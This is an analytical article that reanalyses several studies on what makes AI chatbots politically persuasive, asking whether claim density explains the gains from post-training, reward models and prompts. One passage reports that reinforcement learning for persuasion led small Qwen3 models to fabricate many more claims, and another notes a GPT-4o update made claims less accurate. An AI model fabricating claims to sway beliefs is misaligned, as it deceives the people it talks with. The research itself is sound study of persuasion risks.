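The difference in prompts matters more, because the 0.70 figure is an average over all eight prompts, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra always had the one that produces the most claims. A fairer comparison uses only the 2025 conversations with the information prompt. In Study 3 these averaged 21.8 claims in 6.4 messages, or 3.4 claims per message. With the same prompt, the August 2024 GPT-4o made about 1.0 claim per message in the second round of Study 1, and roughly 1.7 in Study 3 if its conversations were of average length. GPT-5.6 Terra, at 2.01, therefore made more claims per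 message than that older model but fewer than the average for the four models in Study 3. But a newer model is not necessarily larger, and the paper gives no estimate of GPT-5.6 Terra's scale.

The experiment does offer one useful test of whether a claim has a fixed value. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr divided people at random into three groups. The first saw no label, the second saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and the third also learned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The chatbot itself had no information about who was in which group, and it made almost the same number of claims per message in all three: 2.00, 1.98 and 2.04. Opinions moved by 12.6 points in the first group and 13.1 in the second, but by only 6.3 in the third. (These are changes from before the conversation to after it, so they are not directly comparable with the persuasive effects in the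 2025 study.)

People in the third group stayed slightly longer and so received more claims in total, about 8.9 per conversation against 8.0 in the first group, but they were only half as persuaded. They also reported arguing back more in their heads. How much a claim persuades people evidently depends on how they receive it, so a difference in claims between two models leads to a difference in persuasion only if people trust both models about equally.

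## Does post-training make models more persuasive by adding claims?

The answer depends on the kind of post-training. In the 2025 study, using a reward model made open models much more persuasive but added only about one claim per conversation, and that increase explains perhaps 15% of the gain. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 made nearly eight more claims per conversation than the August 2024 version, and those extra claims could explain half or more of its advantage in persuasion.

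### Imitating successful conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues built the SFT training set from the persuasive conversations in Study 1. They excluded conversations with models that were less persuasive on average than a single 200-word message from GPT-4o. From the rest, they kept the quarter in which people's final opinions most exceeded what their starting views and backgrounds predicted. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, which had already been trained on ordinary chats, for three passes over these conversations.

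This is a crude way to find persuasive writing. Some people end up above the prediction because they answered carelessly the first time or were about to change their minds anyway, so a model that imitates these conversations is partly imitating text that didn't persuade anyone. GPT-4o also conducted about three quarters of the eligible conversations, and in the round that supplied most of them it averaged only about 3 claims per conversation, so the Llama models had few examples of claim-heavy persuasion to copy.

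SFT added 0.42 claims per conversation (95% interval 0.26 to 0.58) and 0.26pp of persuasion (−0.17 to 0.69). Only the increase in claims is statistically significant. At 0.30pp per claim, the slope from the comparison of prompts, 0.42 claims should add only 0.13pp of persuasion. The experiment could not have detected such a small effect, so the lack of a significant gain in persuasion is little evidence against the idea that claims persuade.

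The measured effect of SFT also seems to include the effect of losing a strategy prompt. According to the supplement, only the Llama models without SFT received one of the eight strategy prompts, while the SFT models apparently received just the general instruction to persuade. In Study 2, conversations with the basic prompt had 1.6 fewer claims than the average across all eight prompts, and opinion afterwards was about 0.5pp lower. If a model without a strategy prompt behaves like one with the basic prompt, SFT itself added about 2 claims and 0.7pp of persuasion. This adjustment is rough because the prompt averages also include other models, but it shows that the published SFT figures are a poor test of whether added claims explain the gain in persuasion.

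*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that SFT on persuasive data increased the attitude change produced by a misaligned model by 0.30 standard deviations (p = 0.006). A further stage of preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, added nothing. By a rough conversion, the SFT effect in the 2025 study was only about 0.02 standard deviations. The 2026 comparison involved about 340 people and was not preregistered, so the true effect may well be smaller than 0.30. Still, the weak 2025 result may come from that study's particular examples and prompts, and SFT in general may work better.

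### Choosing the best of 12 replies

The reward model was more successful. To build it, Hackenburg and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict how persuasive a whole conversation would be from its first turn, its first two turns, and so on. To stop the model from memorising its training data, they also trained it to predict the participant's next message, whether the participant would give the latest reply a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation afterwards, including how much they felt they had learned.

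Study 2 combined the two methods in a 2×2 design. Each Llama model came in four versions: with neither method, with SFT, with the reward model, and with both. In the last version, the SFT model wrote the 12 candidate replies and the reward model picked one. Participants were about evenly divided between the four versions, and these were the persuasive effects compared with the control group:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B (pp) | Llama 3.1 405B (pp) |
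|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| SFT | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The reward model added 2.32pp on average across both models, with and without SFT. With it, the 8B model had a slightly larger effect than the August 2024 GPT-4o did in the same study (8.6pp), although GPT-4o probably used about 50 times as much pre-training compute.

The first column also appears to be the source of the study's best-known number. According to the abstract, post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, which matches the 8B model's rise from 5.93pp to 8.97pp. Hackenburg and colleagues do not specify the comparison, but no other pair of post-training results in the paper fits as well. The figure is thus the largest relative gain and comes from the weaker of the two Llama models, while the same method gave a 28% gain for the 405B model.

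The University of Oxford's press release *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) attributes the 51% to "targeted post-training, including supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling". This is misleading, since the 8B model reached 8.97 percentage points with the reward model alone, and supervised fine-tuning alone had no significant effect.

The reward model had a much smaller effect on the persuasiveness of developer post-trained models. In Study 2, it made no detectable difference for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 as a group. In Study 3, where it chose from 20 candidates instead of 12, it increased persuasion by 0.80pp on average, ranging from 0.3pp for the August 2024 GPT-4o to 1.3pp for GPT-4.5.

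### How much of the reward model's gain came from claims?

The next table compares the changes in persuasion and claims. The fourth column is the number of extra claims multiplied by 0.30pp, and the last is that product divided by the gain in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues publish the figures in the second and third columns but do not make these calculations.

| Comparison | Gain in persuasion (pp) | Extra claims | Gain expected from claims (pp) | Share mediated |
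|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models, Study 2 | 2.32 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 15% |
| Reward model, developer post-trained models, Study 3 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 12% |
| Reward model, developer post-trained models, Study 2 | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 | no gain to explain |
| SFT, open models, Study 2 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.13 | too uncertain to calculate |

For the open models, about 2pp of the gain comes from something other than the number of claims. Statistical noise can't account for this, because claims explain only 26% of the gain even if we take the end of each 95% interval that favours them most. In that case, the reward model added 1.31 claims, each adding 0.38pp, out of a total gain of 1.89pp.

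The 12% figure is much less certain. The interval for the extra claims runs from just below zero to 0.65, and the interval for the gain in persuasion runs from 0.33pp to 1.26pp. The same calculation with these intervals gives shares from zero to about 75%, so the Study 3 result is consistent with the 15% figure but adds little support for it.

### Could 15% be too low?

The calculation assumes that each claim the reward model added was as persuasive as each claim that prompts added. The reward model's claims might have been more persuasive, because an extra claim may have more effect when a conversation contains few. Judging by the published averages, the Llama models made only about 4 claims per conversation without the reward model. But to account for even half of the gain, each added claim would have to contribute about 1pp, more than three times the usual 0.30pp.

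Counting errors could also matter, but a uniform undercount would not change the result. If GPT-4o missed one claim in three everywhere, the reward model would have added about 1.7 claims instead of 1.15, but each would be worth 0.20pp instead of 0.30pp, because the prompts too would have added more claims than were counted. The product would still be 0.35pp. Random errors should do little harm, since the figures are averages over thousands of conversations. The share would be too low only if GPT-4o was especially likely to miss the kind of claim that the reward model favoured. Conversations with the reward model were also slightly shorter, at 5.8 messages against 6.2, so claims per message rose somewhat more than claims per conversation.

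The result is very different with the other measure of information, participants' agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot." The reward model raised this rating by 3.28 points on a 100-point scale. Across prompts, each extra point goes with 0.40pp more persuasion, so the increase should correspond to about 1.3pp, or 57% of the reward model's gain. The reward model may have picked replies with better information, such as a fact that answered the participant's own objection, but not many more facts. Alternatively, the ratings may partly reflect persuasion itself. In the first case, information would explain much of the gain, but the number of claims still would not.

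The 15% could also be too high. The information prompt changed more than the number of claims, so a claim by itself may increase persuasion by less than 0.30pp.

### A limited choice of replies

The reward model could only choose among replies to the same prompt. If the prompt asked for storytelling, all 12 drafts were presumably stories. The reward model could pick a story with two statistics over one with none, but it could not pick a reply built on studies and figures instead. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this design separates the reward model's effect from the effect of the prompts. They add that letting the reward model choose across prompts would probably make the replies more persuasive.

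It would probably add more claims as well, since prompts change the count so much. So the 15% applies to this particular procedure. A company that trained a model for persuasion without such limits might produce one that makes many more claims, and claims might then explain more of its advantage.

Even with these limits, the reward model seems to have put little weight on the number of claims. Using it added about one claim for every five messages. If it had usually picked the draft with the most claims, the increase should have been larger, unless the 12 drafts had nearly the same number of claims.

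Reinforcement learning is less restricted than picking from a model's drafts, because it changes the model itself. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes experiments that rewarded small Qwen3 models only for shifting a listener's beliefs. On one set of test cases with stubborn listeners, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The listeners appear to have been simulated, and the count of fabrications doesn't show how the total number of claims changed, since false claims may have replaced true ones. But the result suggests that training for persuasion can change what a model asserts far more than choosing among 12 drafts did.

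### Why rising together is not enough

Hackenburg and colleagues do not calculate what share of the reward model's persuasive gain comes from added claims. They rely instead on the finding that claims and persuasion both rose less in the developer post-trained models than in the open ones.

The pattern could appear even if claims had no effect on persuasion. Suppose people respond only to how well a reply answers their objections, and replies that do this well happen to contain slightly more claims. Picking the best draft will then bring a large gain in persuasion and a small increase in claims when the drafts differ a lot, but almost no change in either when they are nearly identical. The authors suggest that developer post-trained models may write more consistent drafts, which would leave the reward model less to choose from. This could explain why both increases were smaller for those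 models.

The reward model's training may also link post-training to claim density. The model was trained on data from Study 1, where the information prompt produced both the most claims and some of the largest changes of opinion. It may therefore have learned to give claim-heavy replies high scores, even if the clearer argument around the claims had persuaded people.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

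The strongest case for claim density as the explanation comes from post-training that the researchers did not control. In a direct comparison in Study 3, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.50pp more persuasive than the August 2024 release (2.91 to 4.09). This is more than twice the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues expect from ten times the compute. They attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training and treat the two versions as equal in scale, although they have only one outside estimate of compute for both.

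The newer version also made far more claims per conversation: over 25 with the information prompt, up from about 11 for the older version, and over 9 with the other prompts, up from about 3. The conversations had only about 6% more messages, so the number of claims per message nearly tripled. The next table applies the earlier calculation to the differences between the two versions. These shares are again not from the paper.

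| Prompt | Extra claims by the newer version | Extra persuasion (pp) | Gain expected from claims (pp) | Share mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 17.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 102% |
| The seven others | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 58% |
| All eight | 7.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 67% |

The claim explanation fits this case much better than it fits the reward model. There are enough extra claims to produce a gain of roughly the right size, and the gaps in persuasion and in claims are both widest with the information prompt.

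However, the 67% is probably too high. With these two models, the information prompt increased persuasion by 0.19pp to 0.23pp per extra claim. At those rates, the share falls to between 43% and 52%.

Comparing the two versions at similar numbers of claims supports the same conclusion. With the information prompt, the older version made 10.9 claims per conversation and moved opinion by 10.4pp. With the other prompts, the newer version made slightly fewer claims, 9.4, but moved opinion by 11.8pp. It therefore kept about 1.5pp, or roughly 40%, of its overall advantage without making more claims. This difference is only about twice its standard error, and the prompts differ in other ways, but it suggests that claims explain some of the gain from the update and leave a substantial part unexplained.

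Even the part of the gain in persuasiveness that seems to come from added claims may have another cause. OpenAI has not published what it changed in the update. The update made the claims less accurate, and it could have made replies longer or more confident as well as denser with claims.

This comparison also makes the "learned a lot" ratings look less convincing. For each percentage point of extra persuasion, the ratings rose by about 1.6 points with the newer GPT-4o and 1.4 with the reward model, even though the newer GPT-4o added more than four times as many claims per percentage point. If the ratings mainly measured how many facts people had received, they should have risen much more with the newer GPT-4o than with the reward model. They probably reflect, at least in part, how far people had been persuaded, so the 57% share for the reward model deserves little weight.

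### The information prompt with different models

Hackenburg and colleagues planned in advance to test whether the information prompt had a larger effect on three other models than on the August 2024 GPT-4o. The table shows the differences. In the first row, the prompt added 6.1 more claims to conversations with GPT-4.5 than to conversations with the August 2024 GPT-4o.

| Model, Study 3 | Further claims from the prompt | Further persuasion (pp) | 95% interval | Expected from claims (pp) |
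|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.1 | 3.15 | 1.35 to 4.94 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 10.5 | 1.71 | −0.04 to 3.47 | 3.1 |
| Grok-3 | 14.3 | 0.95 | −1.41 to 3.31 | 4.3 |

The models that added more claims had smaller gains in persuasion, although the intervals overlap. The claim explanation predicts the opposite. At the usual rate, Grok-3's added claims should have increased persuasion by 4.3pp, which is above even the top of the interval for its actual gain.

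## What happens when a model is made to give fewer claims?

Making models give fewer claims tests the role of claim density more directly than comparing models or prompts does, but the results differ. When frontier models had to write short, slow replies, they made two thirds fewer claims and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points. GPT-4's effect did not measurably fall when an instruction to be brief cut its claims by a third, but it fell by about two thirds when the instructions ruled out facts and reasoning. In every case, something besides the number of claims also changed.

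### Short, slow replies

In their 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI would still persuade better than people if it could write no faster than they do. UK participants gave their opinion on one of ten policies, talked with a persuader, and then gave their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a frontier model working normally and others to one limited to the length and speed of elite debaters' messages. All the models had the information prompt from the 2025 study. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

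Slowing the models down was simple, because the software could hold back each reply for about 92 seconds. Length was harder to control. Models with instructions to write 51 words often miss, and some miss in the same direction every time. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

next target = (51 − share of sample collected × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

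If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through the sample, its next target would be (51 − 30) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words. The constrained replies averaged 55 words, compared with 294 for replies from the unconstrained models.

The constraint cut claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation and made the models 4.2 percentage points less persuasive (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). Conversations lasted 6.4 turns with the constraint and 6.5 without it, so people didn't leave earlier.

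If the 25 missing claims caused the whole loss, each accounted for 4.2 ÷ 25 ≈ 0.17pp, or between 0.11pp and 0.22pp across the interval. At the 2025 slope of 0.30pp per claim, the loss would have been 7.5pp, well above the top of the interval. The 0.17pp estimate is close to the information prompt's gain per claim with Grok-3 (0.13pp) and the March 2025 GPT-4o (0.19pp), two models that also made many claims.

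### What else the constraint changed

Even 0.17pp is too high if short or slow replies are less persuasive for other reasons. With 6.4 replies at 92 seconds each, people spent nearly ten minutes waiting. Their attention may have wandered, or they may have used the time to think of counterarguments. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the second possibility when they suggest that long, rapid messages give people less opportunity to evaluate what they read. A 55-word reply also has less room to explain why a fact matters or to answer an objection.

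The study had no condition that changed only length, only speed or only the number of claims, so the 4.2pp is the combined effect of everything that changed. However, the number of claims did predict persuasion better than word count when both were included in one statistical model. The most useful addition would be a condition in which the model replied instantly in 294 words but made only 12 claims per conversation.

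The researchers also asked people to rate their conversation partner on 100-point scales. If the constraint works by removing information, it should mainly lower the ratings that concern information. Those ratings fell the most, with ratings of the partner's arguments and of how much people had learned each dropping by about 11.8 points. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while people rated the partner 7.5 points more human.

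This fits the claim explanation, but people's ratings of how much they learned partly reflect how much they were persuaded. At the 2025 rate of roughly 1.5 points for each percentage point of persuasion, a 4.2pp loss of persuasion would lower the learning ratings by about 6 points, whatever caused the loss. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by a similar amount. The other 5 or 6 points of the fall in learning ratings are better evidence that people noticed the missing information, but they don't show that the missing information, rather than the waiting, made the models less persuasive.

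### Debaters did as well with fewer claims

The debaters who returned after coaching were in the same experiment, and their results complicate the claim explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the debaters' claims rose 54% after coaching, or by about 1.6 per conversation, which implies about 1.6 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 3.0 claims before coaching and 4.6 after it. The next table relies on this inference, and its claims per 100 words are also calculated from the published averages.

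| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Replies per conversation | Claims per conversation | Claims per 100 words | Persuasion compared with unconstrained AI (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | about 37 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | about 12 | 3.4 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | about 4.6 | 1.7 | −4.1 |

The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and had longer conversations, but it was no more persuasive. The difference in persuasion was 0.0pp, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6pp. That interval excludes the 2.2pp lead that the AI's 7.4 extra claims would have produced at 0.30pp per claim, but not the lead of about 1.2pp they would have produced at 0.17pp per claim.

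Under the constraint, the models packed nearly twice as many claims into every 100 words, yet they became less persuasive.

Perhaps the debaters' claims were better. They had about 16 hours of paid preparation, held about 25 practice conversations and helped choose the issues. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that making many claims could persuade people by raising the chance that each person meets the argument they are most open to. If so, a persuader who is good at guessing that argument would need fewer claims. The models may also be poor at writing in 55 words, since they normally write five times as much. The automated counter may also miss more claims in casual human writing, in which case the true gap is smaller than 7.4.

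A different style of persuasion is a less likely explanation. Across all the groups of human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71% of conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

Coaching was a small test in the other direction because it added 1.6 claims. At the 2025 rate, that should have raised persuasion by about 0.5pp. Persuasion rose by 1.0pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The interval includes both 0.5 and zero, so the result is consistent with the claim explanation and with no effect.

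### Do claims account for AI's lead over humans?

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to separate the number of claims from everything else that distinguishes AI from human persuaders. They fitted a regression of roughly this form:

opinion afterwards = a × log(number of claims) + b × (1 if the persuader is human, 0 if AI) + opinion beforehand and other controls

If AI persuades better only because it makes more claims, b should be close to zero. A negative b means that humans are less persuasive than AI when both make the same number of claims. Before adjustment for the number of claims, humans in the first study trailed AI by 4.6pp (elite debaters) to 8.2pp (ordinary online participants).

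| Conversations included | b (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All except constrained AI | −0.9 | −3.0 to 1.1 |
| All | +1.4 | −0.1 to 3.0 |

Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, and the paper concludes that the pattern is consistent with claims accounting for much of AI's advantage. However, the two estimates have opposite signs. Without the constrained AI, the AI conversations average about 37 claims and the debaters' 3 to 5. With so little overlap, b depends heavily on whether the logarithm is the right curve for joining the two groups. The constrained AI, with 12 claims, partly fills the gap.

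Adding it moves b by 2.3pp in the humans' favour, because the coached debaters were more persuasive than their number of claims predicts. On a logarithmic scale, every halving of the number of claims has the same effect. Going from 37 claims to 12 reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2pp, or about 2.6pp per halving, so going from 12 to 4.6 should reduce it by another 3.6pp. Yet the coached debaters, who made 4.6 claims, were no less persuasive than the constrained AI. The regression can only fit both results by including an advantage for humans that is unrelated to the number of claims.

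With all the conversations included, the number of claims therefore explains slightly more than all of AI's lead, and something else about human persuaders offsets part of the effect of making fewer claims. This resembles a share mediated above 100%, and we should be cautious about treating b ≈ 0 as proof that only claims matter.

The regression is limited because the number of claims was not randomly assigned within each group. It also compares AI models with people, and a single adjustment for being human cannot capture how two AI models may differ in knowledge, judgement and style.

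### A third fewer claims with no loss

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had the model make fewer claims without slowing it down. Each of their US participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI model condensed the answer into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. After three rounds of conversation with GPT-4, which argued against the theory, they rated the sentence again.

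The first experiment had 1,290 participants and eight conditions. One instruction, Concise, told GPT-4 to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. Another, No Facts, told it not to use evidence or reasoning. A third, Just-the-Facts, told it to inform people instead of persuading them. A second experiment, with 903 participants and GPT-5.2, compared a full conversation with a single tailored message.

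| Condition | Claims per conversation | Specific factual claims | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, GPT-4 | 26.2 | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts, GPT-4 | 33.2 | 17.7 | 11.6 |
| Concise, GPT-4 | 17.7 | 7.9 | 13.8 |
| No Facts, GPT-4 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Full conversation, GPT-5.2 | 42.6 | 15.8 | 14.6 |
| Single message, GPT-5.2 | 18.8 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

These figures are not directly comparable with those in the 2025 study. The fall in belief is measured from before the conversation to after it. Most of the fall is a real effect of the conversation, because belief fell by only 1.4 points among people in the second experiment who chatted about something unrelated. The claim counts are also more inclusive, because GPT-4.1 was not told to skip obvious facts when it extracted the claims. Nearly a quarter of the claims in the baseline conversations were definitions or background.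 The third column counts only concrete statements about things like events, records and physical evidence, which are closer to the fact-checkable claims in the 2025 study.

The Concise condition roughly halved the words per conversation, from 1,226 to 588, and removed about a third of the claims. Belief fell slightly more than in the baseline. After adjusting for starting beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimate that it fell 2.7 points more with the shorter replies (95% interval −1.5 to 6.9).

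The experiment had only 137 people in the Concise condition and 333 in the baseline. A difference had to be at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Failing to find a significant loss would therefore be weak evidence, by itself, that there was no loss.

The interval counts against a large, fixed effect for every claim but can't rule out a small one. If the fall in belief were proportional to the number of claims, a third fewer claims would have made the fall about 3.5 points smaller. At 0.30 points per claim, it would have been 2.6 points smaller. Both reductions lie outside the interval. At 0.17 points per claim, the rate from the constrained-AI experiment, the expected reduction is 1.4 points, which is just inside the interval.

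Concise also changed more than the number of claims. GPT-4o rated the first message of each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies, which the researchers combined into five broader scores. Concise messages scored 1.12 standard deviations lower than baseline messages on building rapport, but only 0.35 lower on rebutting the person's claims with facts and logic. The model mostly cut pleasantries. It may also have dropped its weakest claims, in which case the missing third would have been less persuasive than the average claim. Replies still averaged nearly 200 words, so the cut was much milder than the constraint to 55 words.

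Claims fell further in the single message, which had 24 fewer than the full conversation. It reduced belief by 2.8 points less (interval −0.1 to 5.7), so it kept about 79% of the effect. The loss was 0.12 points per missing claim, even though people also could not reply and have their objections answered.

### Claims that answer the person

The number of specific factual claims did not predict how much belief fell. Costello and colleagues pooled 1,963 conversations from both experiments, sorted the claims into six types, and tested each type against the fall in belief, controlling for starting belief, experiment and topic. Each additional specific factual claim was associated with a change of −0.003 points (interval −0.10 to 0.09), and even the top of that interval is well below 0.30.

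The shares of two other types of claim were related to how far belief fell. Belief fell 1.5 points more with an extra 10 percentage points of claims about logic, such as the claim that a faked moon landing would require thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. It fell 2.0 points less with the same increase in moral and political claims.

These comparisons are between individual conversations, so a real benefit of each claim could disappear from the average if the people hardest to persuade asked for the most evidence. The same problem affects the results for logical and moral claims.

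The strategy ratings suggest another reason why the number of claims did not predict how far belief fell. In the baseline condition, first messages with a larger number of specific factual claims scored lower for factual and logical rebuttal (correlation −0.30). A message that lists many facts may respond less to the reasons the person gave. Belief fell further when the rebuttal score was higher, by 4.9 points per standard deviation (interval 2.3 to 7.3). Citing sources and experts also helped, while rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no clear difference.

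No one randomised these strategies, and an AI model supplied the ratings. Still, the results fit the comparison with the debaters, who did well with few claims. Counting claims gives the same weight to a fact that answers someone's main objection as to one they don't care about.

### Forbidding facts altogether

The No Facts condition reduced persuasion much more than Concise did. Belief fell by only 3.8 points, and the adjusted difference from the baseline was 7.2 points (interval 2.8 to 11.4). GPT-4 still made 7.1 claims per conversation, but nearly half were definitions or background, and on average fewer than one was a specific fact.

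*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar ban on factual claims, with AI models that argued for election candidates. According to Costello and colleagues, the ban made the models much less persuasive in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections.

One objection is that such a ban makes the model worse in general. If a voter asks what a candidate has done about housing, a model that can't mention facts has to change the subject. It may then seem evasive or ignorant, and people may trust it less. The ban would then reduce persuasion even if additional facts normally had no effect.

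The wording of the No Facts prompt strengthens this objection. It prohibited rationality, critical thinking and alternative explanations as well as counterevidence, so the model could use neither arguments nor facts. The prompt still required the model to make clear that it thought the theory was false. People had just written down their reasons for believing the theory, and the model had to contradict them without giving any reasons of its own. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt removed several features at once and that "facts" should not be read as a single isolated factor.

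The model could still hold a friendly, fluent conversation. Its No Facts messages scored the same as baseline messages on rapport and 1.8 standard deviations higher on stories and metaphors. They often asked people to think of those affected by the events in question, such as the victims of 9/11. But they scored much lower on rebuttal and citing sources.

In a mediation analysis, the researchers also attributed a drop of 16.0 points to the changes in strategy, mostly the loss of rebuttal. The total drop was only 8.1 points, so the estimated direct effect was a gain of 7.9 points. They decline to report the percentage of the total drop that was mediated, which would be nearly 200%. The No Facts messages were also so unlike the others that the estimate depends on extrapolating far beyond most of the data.

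Experiments that reduce facts without banning them are less open to the objection. Under Concise, GPT-4 could still use whichever facts it thought best, and there was no sign that it became less persuasive. The constrained AI could also choose its facts and did become less persuasive, but it had to write at a human pace. Neither result suggests that each missing claim reduces persuasion by as much as the comparison with No Facts implies, which is about 0.38 points (7.2 ÷ 19.1).

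Some of the 2025 prompts led models away from facts without forbidding them. With the deep canvassing prompt, models made 1.8 claims per conversation but moved opinion by about 6.8pp, or 64% of what the information prompt achieved with 11.9 claims. By comparison, GPT-4 under the No Facts ban kept only 35% of its baseline effect. The subjects and outcomes differ, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but prompting a model to ask questions seems to reduce its persuasive effect less than forbidding it to give reasons.

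## When does prompting for more information fail to persuade more?

In the 2025 study, the information prompt persuaded people more than the other seven prompts did. But in later experiments, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 became less persuasive with the same prompt. In another later study, which used real petitions, the prompt changed people's opinions more than other prompts did but didn't get more of them to sign.

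### Seven models and no overall gain

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants on two American issues. The issues were whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

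In August 2025, four models argued either against the higher wage or for the lower fees. In November, three newer models and Grok 4 argued against whatever view the participant had just given. A random half of the conversations used the 2025 information prompt. The other half used a plain prompt with an instruction to persuade but no advice on how. People in the control group had no conversation, and most watched an unrelated video.

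Participants rated their agreement with the policy on a five-point scale, but the main outcome was only whether they ended up on the chatbot's side, with neutral answers counted as a no. On this measure, the information prompt had no overall advantage over the plain prompt. On the minimum wage, it raised the share of participants on the chatbot's side by 13.9pp over the control condition in August and 14.0pp in November, compared with 13.3pp and 13.7pp for the plain prompt. On immigration, it did slightly worse than the plain prompt both times (19.6pp against 21.0pp in August, and 15.8pp against 18.4pp in November).

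These averages combine models with very different results. The last column of the next table uses the full five-point scale, converted to 0–100 by counting each step as 25 points. The conversion is not in the paper.

| Model | People won over: plain → information (pp) | Average opinion: plain → information (pp of a 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, August | 18.5 → 19.2 | 14.1 → 16.3 |
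| Gemini 2.5 Flash, August | 16.4 → 18.2 | 12.0 → 14.9 |
| GPT-4.1, August | 17.1 → 12.7 | 14.8 → 12.4 |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 → 15.6 | 11.7 → 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, November | 17.4 → 20.3 | 12.6 → 16.2 |
| Gemini 3, November | 15.9 → 13.6 | 12.0 → 13.5 |
| GPT-5, November | 20.4 → 11.0 | 17.0 → 11.0 |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 → 13.7 | 8.2 → 12.5 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model in November with the plain prompt, at 20.4pp (standard error 4.0), but one of the least persuasive with the information prompt, at 11.0pp (2.9). Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17.4pp (5.4) with the plain prompt to 20.3pp (5.2) with the information prompt.

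The standard errors make both changes look less certain than they are. They mostly reflect how much the effect varied with the issue and the side the chatbot took, which affects both prompts. Comparing the prompts within each of the four combinations of issue and side removes most of that variation. GPT-5 was less persuasive with the information prompt in all four, by 2.6pp to 22pp, and the weighted average loss is about 8pp (standard error 1.5pp). The same calculation gives Claude a gain of about 3.5pp (standard error 1.6pp), which is only just distinguishable from zero.

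### A different measure of success

Part of the conflict with the 2025 results comes from the binary outcome, which counts someone who moves from strong to mild opposition as unchanged. The 0–100 scale in the 2025 study would have recorded a large shift. For Gemini 3, for example, the information prompt reduced the number of people the model won over but slightly increased its effect on average opinion.

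On the full scale, the information prompt persuaded slightly more than the plain one for both issues in both experiments. The weighted average of the four differences is about 1pp on a 0–100 scale, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 2pp. (This calculation is also not in the paper.) The average is less than half the information prompt's 2.29pp advantage over the basic prompt in the 2025 study, so the choice of outcome explains only some of the disagreement.

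Most of the rest comes from the two GPT models. Every other model gained on the full scale, by about 2.5pp on average, close to the 2025 result. Leaving out the models that don't fit can't establish a rule, but it shows that the new experiments contain one strong exception rather than a general failure. The exception isn't a fixed trait of OpenAI's models, since GPT-4.5 and both versions of GPT-4o gained from the information prompt in 2025.

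### Ten strategies, rated from 1 to 5

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini batches of the November conversations, along with each group's persuasive effect, and asked it to suggest why some had worked better. They merged its suggestions into ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated each of 4,790 conversations on every strategy, from 1 (absent) to 5 (pervasive). The researchers compared the ratings with opinion change, one strategy at a time.

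Each extra point in GPT-5.2's rating of a conversation for explicit sources, evidence and numbers was associated with only 0.007 steps more opinion change on the five-point scale (95% interval −0.013 to 0.026). An extra point for calls to action, such as urging someone to phone their state representative, was associated with 0.379 steps more (0.337 to 0.421). A research assistant's ratings of 100 conversations correlated well with GPT-5.2's on both strategies (0.88 and 0.91), but poorly on some others, such as hedging (0.11).

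These are associations, and agreement may have led to the calls to action rather than resulted from them. A chatbot has more reason to suggest calling a politician once the person agrees with it. In one conversation in the appendix, the chatbot celebrates being "on the same page" with the participant, then tells them to contact their representatives. Similarly, opinions changed less in conversations with more argumentative framing, perhaps because stubborn people gave the chatbot more to argue with. Chen and colleagues warn that the models may have adapted their strategies to how receptive people were.

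The result for sources and numbers is also weaker evidence against the claim explanation than it seems. At the top of the interval, raising the rating from 1 to 5 would add 0.10 steps, or about 2.6pp on a 0–100 scale, which is as large as the information prompt's advantage in 2025. The estimate also pools all the models, so GPT-5's losses with the information prompt offset the other models' gains. When the researchers compared only conversations with the same model and prompt, the estimate was 0.019 and the interval was twice as wide.

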